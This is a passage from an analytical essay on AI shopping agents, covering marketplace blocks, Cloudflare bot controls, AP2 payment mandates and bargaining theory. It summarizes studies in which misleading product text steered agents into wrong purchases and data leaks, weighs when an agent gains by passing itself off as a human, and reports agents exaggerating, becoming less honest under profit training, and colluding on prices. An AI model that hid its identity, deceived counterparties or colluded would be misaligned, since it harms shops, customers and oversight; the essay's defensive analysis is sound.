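The ruling may also give developers a reason to run agents on the customer's computer. Cooley warns that agents face greater legal risk if they don't route their traffic through that computer. But a shop can most easily mistake an agent for a person when it runs in the customer's own browser.

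### What marketplaces ask of buying agents

Amazon asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, an agent that runs in Meta's cloud. Meta declined, and on September 20 Amazon began blocking Muse. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a popup saying that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating the Conditions of Use they had agreed to. According to Daodu, the block was still in place in mid-October.

According to Constantin, Amazon complains that Meta never told it Muse would access the store, that Muse doesn't identify itself, and that it appears to capture customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent can't see passwords or payment methods. Amazon also objects that agents bypass its personalized shopping pages, which is a commercial objection that a better credential wouldn't remove. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic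 shopping*, describes the dispute as part of a wider fight over who will control the customer relationship when agents do the buying.

Amazon says agents should "operate openly" and respect a shop's decision about whether to take part. It asks agents to identify themselves but doesn't promise to admit those that do, so if Muse identified itself, it would mainly become easier for Amazon to block.

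TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents. JPMorgan Chase has blocked outside agents from customers' accounts. Daodu attributes both companies' decisions to concerns about liability and about identities they can't verify.

eBay and Shopify have focused on whether a person reviews the order. In February 2026, eBay changed its user agreement to forbid "buy-for-me agents" and other automated tools that try to place orders without human review, unless eBay has given permission. Shopify added a notice to its merchants' robots.txt files in July 2025 that ruled out automated purchases without a final review step. A robots.txt notice can't stop anyone, but it does show which purchases Shopify was prepared to accept.

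An open mandate doesn't clearly satisfy either rule, because both marketplaces wanted a person to review the finished order. Anna could come back to approve the closed mandates, but then she would gain little over an ordinary checkout. A marketplace that wants to admit agents whose users are away would have to change its rule and learn to read mandates.

### Cloudflare's new defaults

Most shops lack Amazon's lawyers and engineers, and may keep the settings their security provider chooses. One such provider, Cloudflare, says more than 20 percent of web domains use its network. Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules* announced on July 1, 2026 that Cloudflare would let every customer set separate rules for bots that index pages for search, bots that collect training data, and agents that act for a person.

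Since September 15, sites new to Cloudflare have blocked agents and training bots by default on pages that display ads. Existing customers on the free plan get the same defaults unless they change their settings, according to FutureCIO (2026). Lee and Becker reason that an ad is a sign the owner wanted a person to see the page.

These defaults probably matter more to sites that review boots than to shops that sell them, because many product pages carry no ads. Cloudflare also classes checkout actions separately as "Transact", which isn't one of the three kinds of bot in the new simple controls. But Anna's agent will choose worse boots if it can't read the reviews, and a shop can use the same controls to block agents on every page.

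Cloudflare gives a "Verified" label to bots whose operators represent themselves honestly and don't abuse their access. The label used to let a bot in by default, but now the site's owner must also allow that kind of bot. A site that blocks agents also blocks the Verified ones, according to Cloudflare's *Block AI Bots*.

Lee and Becker want a web where "being honest about what you do earns you more access, not less". Cloudflare blocks unverified bots by default, so an honest agent does get more access than other bots that Cloudflare recognizes, but no more than an agent that Cloudflare mistakes for a person. Lee and Becker acknowledge part of this problem, writing that bot traffic is blending with human traffic and that their system may not reach beyond users who can accept being identifiable.

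This could change if the planned setting that Lohe and Allen described gives agents registered with Visa or Mastercard a better chance of getting in than agents posing as people.

### When it pays to announce

Suppose a share *d* of shops admits an agent that announces itself and a share *u* admits the same agent when it doesn't. Let *v* be what an order is worth to the agent's operator, and *h* the expected cost per attempt of being caught hiding, including lost access and lawsuits. An operator that cares only about money will have its agent announce itself when

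*dv > uv − h, or h > (u − d)v.*

If 70 percent of shops admit an agent that announces itself, 95 percent admit one that passes as a person, and an order is worth $10, hiding gains an average of $2.50 per attempt before the cost of hiding. A flexible maximizer would hide whenever that cost was below $2.50. A bounded agent that had ruled out passing as a person would announce itself anyway and lose access to a quarter of the shops.

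Registration could reverse the result by raising *d* above *u*. Better detection would also help, by lowering *u* and raising *h*. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues cite research showing that sites can tell browser agents from people by their behavior, but that challenges such as CAPTCHAs don't reliably stop the agents. A shop that relies on such challenges may therefore turn away more of the agents that respect its barriers than of those that don't.

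People also disagree about whether an agent in Anna's browser is hiding. Perplexity compared its Assistant to Safari filling in an address at checkout. de Valois-Franklin and colleagues regarded their own browser sessions as a person browsing with some assistance, but conceded that a site's operator might disagree. If that view prevails, even an agent with careful limits could use Anna's browser without identifying itself.

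### ChatGPT hands back the checkout

In September 2025, OpenAI introduced a checkout inside ChatGPT, built on the Agentic Commerce Protocol, so that customers could buy without leaving the chat for the merchant's website. In March 2026, it scaled the feature back and returned purchases to merchants' own checkouts.

That protocol's payment tokens already limited what ChatGPT could spend, so the retreat is some evidence that limiting an agent's authority isn't enough by itself to make a new way of buying succeed. It doesn't show that merchants refused ChatGPT for lack of proof. When customers finish the purchase at the shop's own checkout, the shop again sees the usual signs of a human buyer and has less need for a mandate. But if an agent completes the form for them, it again has to get past the shop's bot filters.

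### How many purchases carry proof

The most direct test of the predictions would be the share of agents' purchases that come with a mandate or a network signature. The main sales figures, from Meta (for Muse) and Forter, don't separate those purchases from the rest.

The census of 555 sites gives a rough idea of how many shops could accept AP2 mandates through UCP. To do so, a shop must publish a list of features. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues could check for this list at 429 sites and found it at 28, so at most 6.5 percent of those sites could have accepted mandates this way. Of the 28 lists, 21 pointed to stores on a single e-commerce platform.

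A shop might accept mandates or signatures in other ways, so this isn't an upper limit on all proof. Growth in agents' sales doesn't show that mandates are spreading either, since a shop can process Muse's single-use card numbers like any other card.

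## What a valid mandate proves when the agent has been deceived

A shop that can read mandates still has to decide what a valid one tells it. According to AP2, a checkout mandate gives the merchant proof that the agent "is authorized to purchase" the order it has put together. When an order for Anna's boots arrives with a valid mandate, the shop might draw any of these conclusions:

- The record is intact, so nobody has changed it since signing.
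- The purchase is within the limits Anna approved.
- The purchase is what Anna wanted.

De Valois-Franklin and colleagues regard a mandate as strong evidence for the facts signed in it, but not as strong evidence that the signed basket matches what the person asked for.

### An intact record

Researchers who studied agent payments in 2026 mostly assumed the signatures were sound, and their results didn't depend on forging one. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), Aviv, Gandh and colleagues surveyed AP2 version 0.2 in August, listed 48 threats, and rated eight as high-risk in at least one of five ways of setting up the protocol. They found no complete public deployment, so they built their own and demonstrated all eight threats there. The mandates remained valid even when the purchase no longer reflected what the user wanted.

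Eight outside experts rated samples of the threats, and 111 of their 120 ratings matched the original severity level. This agreement supports the severity ranking, but it doesn't show how often any of these failures would happen in real shopping.

A signature also protects only the contents of the signed record. In AP2's reference code, Anna's agent can send an unsigned assessment of fraud risk alongside the payment mandate, and the wallet company and payment processor may rely on it when deciding whether to ask for extra authentication. Aviv and colleagues would accept such an assessment only if an authorized party had signed it. They would also make agents refuse to fall back to AP2 version 0.1, which lacks some protections against reuse even though its signatures are still valid.

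### A purchase within the limits

An intact mandate can still authorize too much spending if someone uses it twice. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay, February 2026) examines this problem in version 0.1 and tests whether a mandate works only once and only for its intended task and merchant.

In one simulation, a checker that verified only signatures and expiry dates caught none of the misuse, which was predictable because it had no way to detect reuse. A checker that also recorded each use and compared the context caught all of it, and took about 3.8 milliseconds per request. The more useful findings are that a system needs both extra checks and that they take little time.

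Version 0.2 fixes part of this by tying each closed mandate to one checkout, but AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* still doesn't require payment companies to reject overlapping uses of an open mandate.

Jiang and colleagues found related gaps in September, when they compared AP2 with ACP, MPP and x402. They wrote a formal model of each protocol and used the program Tamarin to search for any sequence of steps that would break a given security property, assuming an attacker controlled the network. They examined 86 cases covering 18 properties. Forty revealed previously undocumented problems, ten of them in AP2. For each one, they added the missing rule and used Tamarin to prove that the property then held.

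They don't give an AP2 version number, but they model the checkout and payment mandates that version 0.2 uses. The known problems they list include open mandates that checkers don't limit to one use, and budgets that checkers may miscount when several payments arrive at the same time. So the reuse problem appears to remain in version 0.2, at least for open mandates.

Two of the new findings concern limits that a checker might fail to enforce. AP2's software library can compare a payment mandate with the final order, but programmers can leave that comparison out, so a checker can approve a mandate that belongs to a different order. The library can also match one merchant to another on a user's approved list if their records lack a unique identifier. Making the comparison compulsory and requiring an authenticated identifier would fix these problems. The findings show only what the library allows,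 and a wallet company may already have stricter checks.

Limits can also get lost when the agent pays in stablecoins. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a buyer who allows $25 for a coffee subscription by Friday. Her wallet signs a permission that shows the right merchant, amount and date. But in some token formats, the date limits only when someone can register the permission, and the right to spend the money continues after Friday. These formats also don't fix who finally receives the money.

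A study by You and colleagues generated 2,130 signed payment objects and tested them against the programs that would carry them out. Of these, 1,680 allowed a transfer outside the mandate, and 265 of those passed two common checks, one on the displayed details and expiry date and the other on approved addresses. The researchers' checker, which works out every transfer a signature would permit and compares each with the mandate, rejected all 1,680 and accepted the other 450.

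The mix of good and bad objects was chosen deliberately, so these figures don't show how common the problem is. AP2's sample code for stablecoin payments uses a format that can comply with a mandate if the wallet fills in the details correctly.

### What Anna wanted

A valid mandate is weakest as evidence that Anna wanted this particular purchase. *Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta, 2026) tested this inference in January with a shopping agent built on version 0.1. Asked for outdoor basketball shoes, the agent ranked the promoted product first in 10 of 10 trials when a product description contained misleading text, and in none of 10 without the text. In another 10 trials, which tested whether the agent kept customers' data separate, it exposed someone else's data twice. All the mandates were still valid.

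Debi and colleagues recommend filtering outside text before the model reads it and having software separate from the model approve access to sensitive data. They didn't test either safeguard, and they used only one shopping request.

The flaw survives in version 0.2. In September, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, tested the unmodified version 0.2.0 sample agent for purchases with the user present. They measured how often misleading product text made three guarantees fail:

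| Guarantee | Trials | Failure rate | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent looks up only the signed-in customer's payment methods | 50 | 90% | Don't let the agent choose whose account to look up |
| The signed basket matches what the shop displayed | 50 | 56% | Compare the basket with a saved copy of the listing |
| The agent's choice reflects the customer's request | 90 | 73.3% | Ask the customer before paying more than the cheapest match |

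Louck and colleagues refined the misleading text over several rounds, so these are failure rates against a determined attacker. Anna shouldn't expect anything like them on an ordinary shopping trip. The failure rate also depends on the model. The 73.3 percent comes from a newer Google model than the other two figures, and the older model failed 23.3 percent of the time on the same test. Google accepted the account-lookup problem as a bug of moderate severity and was working on a fix when the paper came out.

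Software can catch a wrong lookup or an altered basket by comparing it with a trusted record. In the study, the repairs caught every type of alteration this way without rejecting a legitimate order. But the basket comparison accepted all 68 baskets that resulted from a misled agent's choice, because each contained a real product at its displayed price.

In those cases, the only remaining fix is to ask the customer. The confirmation rule flagged all 68 baskets, but it also interrupted all 16 legitimate requests for a premium product that didn't include a budget, though none of the eight that did. The rule doesn't protect a customer who approves every prompt without reading it, and it never triggers a prompt when a bad product is also the cheapest.

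An honest shop can learn less from a valid mandate if the agent may have been deceived, and a dishonest shop may benefit from having one. Suppose a shop's page misleads Anna's agent into buying the wrong boots. The mandate still shows that she authorized the order, so the shop can use it against her in a dispute. A saved copy of the listing would be much better evidence for Anna.

### A narrow mandate and a broad one

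AP2's defenders can reply that a mandate doesn't need to improve the agent's judgment. AP2's design allows for the possibility that a model may choose badly, and relies on the limits to keep the worst-case impact "strictly bounded".

Suppose Anna's agent could buy the Tarn for $148, including delivery. Her narrow mandate allows one pair of the Tarn, from either of two named shops, for at most $150. Her broad mandate allows one pair from a list of forty, from any shop, for at most $250. If every checker does its job, the two mandates give these results:

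| What goes wrong | Narrow mandate | Broad mandate |
|---|---|---|
| The payment would go to a shop Anna didn't name | Refused | Passes |
| The Tarn's total rises to $200 | Refused | Passes |
| The basket contains a separate extra item | Refused | Refused |
| The agent picks a worse pair for $148 | Refused | Passes if the pair is on the list |
| The agent lies to the shop about Anna | Passes | Passes |

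Louck and colleagues attacked an agent that had left the payee list and amount range empty. AP2's sample agent for purchases in the user's absence sets both. They then applied these two checks to failures they had already recorded from 27 models. The payee list rejected all 634 payments to the wrong seller. A ceiling at the requested price rejected all 534 inflated prices and all 567 switches to a more expensive product.

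Neither check stopped any of the 597 baskets with an unrequested extra, because the total hadn't changed. AP2's line-items constraint should catch an extra that appears as a separate item, but Louck and colleagues didn't apply it. An extra bundled into a single listed product would be harder to catch. The researchers also didn't run a live test of misled choices on the agent with limits, so the results show what the checks would have refused, not how that agent would behave.

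With the narrow mandate, the agent can overpay by at most $2. With the broad one, it can pay $102 more for a pair that is no more use to Anna than the Tarn. (If the list includes boots she can't wear, she could waste the whole $250.) But the broad mandate also lets the agent find a bargain or buy something else if the Tarn sells out. Let *r* be the chance that someone misleads the agent into the $102 overpayment, or the $2 one under the narrow mandate, and *G* what the extra flexibility is worth to Anna per purchase. The narrow mandate is better when

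*r × ($102 − $2) > G.*

If the flexibility is worth $5, Anna should choose the narrow mandate once the agent is likely to be misled on more than 5 percent of purchases.

For the same reason, a budget only partly protects a customer whose agent has been misled. Louck and colleagues are inconsistent about whether a budget removes the need for confirmation. They say in one place that it does, and in another that their confirmation rule would still check expensive switches under a generous budget. If setting a budget turns off the confirmation prompt, Anna's $250 limit would make the $102 overpayment easier.

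The cap also has to be the one Anna set. In one of Aviv and colleagues' demonstrations, a user asks for a camera for no more than $50, but the agent drafts a mandate that allows up to $80 and any payee. The user approves it because the merchant says the purchase may need the extra room and no warning appears. An $80 charge later passes every check. AP2 has enforced the mandate correctly, but the mandate didn't match the user's request. Aviv and colleagues want the consent screen to show the exact maximum and warn when there is no restriction on payees. They also want it to reject any maximum above the one the user gave, using ordinary software to compare the two.

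*ActWithin* (2026) extends the defenders' reply by assuming that an attacker already controls the payment agent. A trusted payer signs the permitted payments in advance, and a separate execution point checks each request, deducts the money and updates the shared totals. Suppose Acme has approved both $3,800 and $4,000 as possible amounts for an invoice still under revision. The execution point can stop the agent from paying both, but its automatic checks can't determine which amount is now correct.

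### Tighter limits or better judgment

The studies support starting with tighter limits and stricter enforcement of the limits that mandates already contain. Limits protect Anna whether a shop misled her agent, someone took it over or it made a mistake, and they are easy to check. Many of the fixes, such as enforcing single use and matching each payment to the final order, don't require anyone to trust the agent.

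The studies also support a behavioral guarantee, but mainly for people who want to give their agents broad mandates. Louck and colleagues found that models differed widely on the test of misled choices. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed 1.2 percent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 failed 41.1 percent, while 17 Google models ranged from 23.3 to 73.3 percent. Claude Opus 5 tended to check a doubtful claim with the merchant, suggest another product or decline to recommend the unfamiliar one. A reliable test of this kind of judgment would be worth paying for if Anna wanted to set a $250 limit and leave the choice of boots to her agent.

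An ordinary certificate for resisting prompt injection might not be enough to show that an agent resists deception. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed instructions hidden in product text in 7 of 90 scenarios but acted on false factual claims in 9 of 32. The scenarios differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an agent can learn to ignore hidden instructions and still act on false information.

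This kind of guarantee doesn't clearly favor bounded agents either. An agent that never lies to a shop can still believe the shop's false claims. A bounded agent would have an advantage only if its limits ruled out a relevant act, such as paying more than the price of the cheapest match without asking Anna.

*SoK: Blockchain Agent-to-Agent Payments* (2026) suggests that payment systems should consider an agent's past behavior, such as how much it has spent, how often it transacts and with whom. That could help a wallet company notice an agent that suddenly spends differently, but it probably wouldn't catch a single plausible but wrong purchase, such as the wrong pair of boots.

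An agent's good judgment can't replace the limits. *Signed but Unbound* (2026) points out that tools for constraining an agent's decisions don't address what a signed payment permits once it leaves the agent. Even a careful agent could sign a stablecoin permission that lasts longer than Anna intended.

Merchants have less reason than Anna to demand proof of good judgment. An honest shop would get fewer returns and complaints from agents that are hard to fool, but a shop that profits from misleading agents would rather they lacked that protection. The demand is therefore more likely to come from principals, and from the wallet companies and banks that handle their complaints.

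## Whether bounded agents get better or worse deals

A limit that protects Anna from her own agent can also lower the price she pays, because a seller may settle for less when the buyer can't go any higher. But it can lose her the deal if the seller won't go that low.

### The buyer who can't pay more

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) imagined a buyer who wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. If he just says that $16,000 is his limit, the seller has little reason to believe him. So he makes a binding bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so $16,000 is now his real limit. Once he shows the seller the bet, the seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

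An agent with fixed authority has the same effect. Schelling gives the example of an agent whose board of directors has authorized $16,000 and can't meet again for months, so the seller gains nothing by pressing the agent for more.

This works only if the seller sees the limit before committing to a price. If the seller never sees it, the buyer has given up flexibility for nothing, and if the seller has already committed to $19,000, there is no sale. The limit also has to be hard to lift. With the bet, for example, the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer.

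Online shops usually commit first, because a posted price is a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If a shop sells the Tarn boots for $139 and doesn't haggle, Anna can't get them by proving that her agent can pay only $130. A visible limit can lower the price only where the seller negotiates, as many suppliers to businesses do.

An AP2 mandate isn't much of a commitment either. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* treats an agent as a commitment device when its instructions are irreversible, but Anna can raise her limit by signing a new mandate. The seller also can't tell whether her agent already has another mandate with a higher limit. Acme's procurement agent is closer to Schelling's example, because it can't pay more than $5,000 until Jane and a second approver agree.

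### A $90 ceiling

Suppose an item is worth $120 to a buyer and costs the seller $80. Both sides gain at any price in between. The *Nash bargaining solution*, named after the mathematician John Nash, is the price that maximizes the product of their gains:

*(120 − price) × (price − 80)*

This product is largest at $100, where each side gains $20. If the buyer's agent can prove that it can't pay more than $90, the product is largest at $90, because it rises with the price up to $100. The buyer then gains $30 and the seller $10.

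If the item costs the seller $95, the flexible agent pays $107.50, halfway between $95 and $120, while the agent with the ceiling can't buy it.

| Seller's cost | Flexible agent pays | Buyer's gain | Agent with a $90 ceiling pays | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | $100 | $20 | $90 | $30 |
| $95 | $107.50 | $12.50 | No deal | $0 |

Let *h* be the chance that the seller's cost is $95. The ceiling pays only when

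*30(1 − h) > 20(1 − h) + 12.50h,*

which means *h* has to be below about 44 percent.

The seller does worse against the ceiling in both cases, gaining $10 instead of $20 in one and nothing instead of $12.50 in the other. Bargaining therefore gives some buyers a reason to show a limit but gives sellers no reason to demand one.

A $96 ceiling would help the buyer more. The agent would pay $96 at either cost and the buyer would gain $24 each time, which is better than having no ceiling. But this assumes that a seller with a cost of $95 will accept a $1 profit. Schelling allowed for a seller who refuses out of spite. A shop that deals with thousands of agents has a more practical reason to refuse, because if it accepts $96 from one agent, the others may soon arrive with $96 ceilings too.

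A price limit that someone else enforces gives an agent the same advantage however the agent makes decisions. A flexible maximizer with a proven $90 ceiling pays the same $90 as a bounded agent.

### Showing the budget or hiding it

AP2 normally hides Anna's maximum price from the shop, so the maximum gives her no leverage. In *Game-Playing Agents*, Katz (1991) concluded that a contract the other side can't see doesn't work as a commitment if everyone knows that the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort, and that a contract exists that solves the usual problems between them.

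Katz adds that these conditions typically don't hold. Terms that a principal adopted for other reasons may then also commit the agent. For example, if shops know that most people cap their shopping agents' spending for fear of prompt injection, a shop might keep its price below the usual cap without seeing a particular agent's mandate.

Showing the maximum can raise the price the buyer pays when the maximum is higher than the price the seller would otherwise have accepted. Suppose a seller with a cost of $80 thinks the item is equally likely to be worth $100 or $120 to the buyer. It offers a price of $95, halfway between its cost and the average value of $110. Then the buyer's agent shows a mandate to spend up to $110. Nobody who valued the item at $100 would authorize that much, so the seller concludes that it is worth $120 to the buyer and raises its price to $100, halfway between $80 and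 $120, which costs the buyer an extra $5.

Many buyers probably set their agent's maximum above the price they expect to pay. An agent could show its mandate only when the maximum is low. But if many agents did that, sellers would learn to treat a hidden maximum as a sign of a high one.

### Programs that can read each other

Visible instructions can cover more than a maximum price. In *Observable Contracts*, Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) study games in which players send agents whose contracts everyone knows. They show that suitable contracts can make any *Pareto optimal* outcome of the original game the unique equilibrium when agents play. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off.

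This result doesn't favor buyers. When the seller's cost is $80, every price from $80 to $120 is Pareto optimal, including those that give the seller nearly all the gain.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, went further and let the agents' programs read one another. Suppose Anna's agent and a shop's agent can each be honest about their position or exaggerate, with these gains:

| | Shop's agent is honest | Shop's agent exaggerates |
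|---|---|---|
| Anna's agent is honest | $10 each | Anna $0, shop $15 |
| Anna's agent exaggerates | Anna $15, shop $0 | $4 each |

Exaggerating pays an agent more whatever the other agent does. Two agents that are free to choose whichever act pays more will therefore both exaggerate and get $4 each, although both sides would have preferred $10. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

Now suppose both sides submit the same program: "If the other program is identical to this one, be honest. Otherwise, exaggerate." The programs match, so both are honest and each side gains $10. If the shop submits any other program, Anna's program exaggerates and the shop gets at most $4. Neither side can do better by switching programs.

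A verifiable rule against exaggerating gives bounded agents an advantage that a price ceiling doesn't. A program that rules out exaggerating to its own copy earns more than one that always chooses whichever act is better for it, because the copy can check what the program will do.

But it doesn't guarantee a fair deal. Tennenholtz proves that such programs can support any feasible result that gives each side at least what it could secure if the other tried to minimize its payoff, which here is $4. For example, Anna's agent could always be honest while the shop's exaggerates half the time. Anna would average $5 and the shop $12.50, and neither could gain by submitting a different program.

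The programs also have to match exactly, so a harmless change to one would end the cooperation. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call these equilibria "very brittle" and study programs that run each other instead of comparing text, so that two programs that act the same get the same treatment.

Commercial agents are a long way from this kind of mutual inspection. An operator is unlikely to let a rival read its prompts or run its model. Hardware attestation could let two agents compare hashes without revealing their code, but a routine update would change an honest agent's hash, and the other agent would no longer recognize it.

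### Bargaining experiments with different limits

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, varied the buyer's budget. Nine models bargained with one another over 50 products in electronics, vehicles and real estate. Each buyer had one of five budgets, from 20 percent below the seller's estimated wholesale cost to 20 percent above the retail price. The seller wasn't told the budget, and the buyer was told to keep it private unless revealing it was necessary.

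Buyers with smaller budgets got larger discounts. The gap between the highest and lowest average discount was nearly 9 percentage points. Some of this gap may exist because an agent with a small budget can't properly complete an expensive deal. But agents with large budgets also tended to accept a price as soon as it was affordable, even though their instructions were to get the lowest price possible. A hidden limit can therefore affect the price by changing how hard the buyer's agent bargains, without giving the agent any leverage over the seller.

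Large budgets also hurt buyers whose agents revealed them early in the conversation. Sellers then raised their offers toward the budget, sometimes above the retail price, and the agents accepted.

A more recent experiment suggests the opposite. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) varied which side knew the other's true price limit. Two copies of the same model bargained over cheap goods such as rice and soap. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer's and seller's agents each named a price and sent a message. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. The experiment ran 80 trials per condition for each of five models.

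Knowing the buyer's limit should have helped the seller. Instead, the buyer got a larger share of the available gain:

| Model | Buyer's share when neither side knows the other's limit | Buyer's share when only the seller knows the other's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 49% | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44% | 59% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40% | 58% |

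The same thing happened in reverse when only the buyer knew the other side's limit. The agents' offers seem to explain this. In about two-thirds of trials, the uninformed agent opened with a price the other side could not accept. The informed agent opened more modestly and conceded more.

So sellers' agents don't always set a price just under a limit they're shown, at least with these models. I wouldn't expect that to last if sellers trained their agents to use the information. The limit in this experiment was also the item's full value to the buyer, rather than a lower ceiling meant to win a better price.

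A seller may also be able to estimate the budget without seeing the mandate. In *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026), an agent shopped for headphones on behalf of consumers willing to pay between $50 and $500. In half of the 720 conversations the agent had a confidential dollar budget, and in the other half it had only a description of the consumer, such as a consultant who travels often. Another model then read each conversation and estimated the most the consumer would pay.

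The estimate rose by $1.00 for every extra dollar the consumer was willing to pay when the agent had a description, but by only 21 cents when it had a confidential budget. Removing personal details from the conversations afterward hardly helped, because the agent's questions and choices still revealed what the consumer would pay. Alavi and Nozari measured only the estimates, not how much more a seller would have charged. But if Anna wants to hide what she can afford, giving her agent a confidential budget may protect her better than describing her life to it.

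### Budget breaches

In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, nothing outside the agent enforced the budget. Buyers exceeded it in anywhere from 0.36 percent of cases, for GPT-4o-mini, to 11.76 percent, for the small model Qwen2.5-7B. A limit matters most when money is tight, and every breach occurred when the budget was below the retail price.

Better models are mostly better at staying within a budget and avoiding bad deals. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could choose a product within a stated budget from a page of eight, and the newest models tested made almost no errors. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that more capable models were more reliable at avoiding supply contracts that would leave them worse off.

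Some newer tests check for breaches before any money moves. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) counts any offer beyond the agent's limit as a critical violation. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) includes a case in which an otherwise attractive product costs 20 percent more than the user's stated ceiling. Early detection also helps in bargaining. If Anna's agent offers $160 with a $150 mandate, her wallet company will block the payment, but the seller has already learned that she might pay more.

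### Good limits and poor choices

An agent can stay within its budget and still get a bad deal. In Allouah and colleagues' mock store, GPT-4.1 missed the cheapest of several otherwise identical products about 9 percent of the time when the price difference was small. Position on the page also mattered. If Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product 4.5 percent of the time in the bottom right corner, it would choose the same product about five times as often in the middle of the top row.

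Sellers could exploit such habits. When another model rewrote one product's description to appeal to buying agents, that product's average market share rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buyer's model. Most rewrites made no clear difference, but a few raised the share by more than 20 points.

Agents were even less careful about comparing offers in Bansal, Hua and colleagues' *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer's agent looked for a business that could supply everything the customer wanted, such as a particular dish and outdoor seating. The customer's gain was

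*value if the purchase met every requirement, otherwise zero − price paid.*

The businesses' agents didn't know the customers' budgets. When a search supplied the three best matches, some models came close to the highest possible total gain. But every model favored the first offer it received, choosing it 60 to 100 percent of the time in a test of otherwise equal offers. Being first was worth 10 to 30 times as much as being last.

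A visible ceiling does little to help an agent that takes the first acceptable offer. If the first seller asks for $89, an agent with a $90 ceiling may pay it without learning that the next seller would have asked for $75. These results come from models that were new in 2025, and current models may compare offers more carefully.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested AI agents bargaining over real goods. In December 2025, 69 employees each gave an agent $100 to spend and a list of belongings to sell. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without consulting the employees. In parallel runs, Anthropic randomly gave some people a weaker model.

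On average, the stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more than the weaker model did and bought it for $2.45 less. The median price was $12. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices those sellers had set. People with the weaker model mostly didn't notice that they had done worse.

One agent said it had up to $100 for a bicycle, then negotiated the seller down from $75 to $65. This was a single friendly deal between colleagues, but it shows that an agent can reveal its budget without spending all of it. Everyone in the experiment had the same $100 budget, so it can't show how a smaller limit would have affected the deals.

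### Agents told to maximize profit

If flexible maximizers get much better deals, Anna may not want a bounded agent. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested part of this premise by training a small model, Qwen3-8B, to increase its own gains from bargaining. It got better deals and became less honest. When they trained the buyer and seller together, the deals favored the seller, and the two sides gained less in total than the untrained agents had.

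Without this training, misleading the other side didn't get agents better prices. Agents that knew the other side's limit had average honesty scores between 1.0 and 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 0 means outright lies and 1 means misleading but technically true, yet they still got the smaller share. This suggests an agent could give up misleading sellers without getting much worse prices, though the experiment didn't include an agent that had ruled out misleading them.

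Maximizers on the seller's side can also raise prices for everyone. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), pricing agents told to maximize profit charged an average of 1.67 units. The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.93, so the average was more than 40 percent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that refining agents' prompts for profit made their collusion more stable.

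After being told to avoid collusion, the agents raised their average price to 1.90, and their profits fell below those of the agents that had received no such instruction. Fines from a second "warden" agent reduced the price only to 1.64. Steering the model's reasoning directly reduced it to 1.49 and eliminated nearly all the extra profit.

That last result explains why sellers wouldn't adopt this kind of restraint voluntarily. A bounded pricing agent gives its customers a better deal at its owner's expense. Pressure to adopt it would have to come from customers who could verify the restraint, or from a certification requirement like the one the paper proposes.

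### Limits that a seller can check

The experiments test parts of Schelling's argument separately. Zhu and colleagues varied the limits, but the sellers couldn't verify them. Miceli-Barone and colleagues varied who knew the limits by truthfully telling the agents what they were, so no agent had to prove its limit or decide whether to reveal it.

In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), the environment enforces each buyer's budget, which an ordinary prompt can't do, but the seller can't see the budgets. In the example, one buyer has $38.37 and another has $25.83 for a product listed at $34.99, and the seller has to work out from their offers which one is worth pursuing.

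*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) comes closest to letting agents rely on each other's commitments. Before a game begins, the agents negotiate what each will do for the other. Software enforces the agreement in some versions, while in another a judge interprets the agents' conversation later. Both sides know the terms, but these are promises to help each other in a game, not limits on what a buyer can pay. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes software that would check negotiating messages against the rules before delivering them. If an agent's limit were one of those rules, the software could stop an offer above it.

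None of these experiments tested a buyer with an enforced ceiling below the item's value that the seller could verify. A direct test would give the same agent a proven ceiling in some negotiations, a hidden one in others, and none in the rest, while varying the seller's costs. It would also need to count a failed negotiation as a gain of zero. If the researchers compared only completed purchases, the $90 ceiling would seem to benefit the buyer at any value of *h*, because the average would leave out the sales it prevented.
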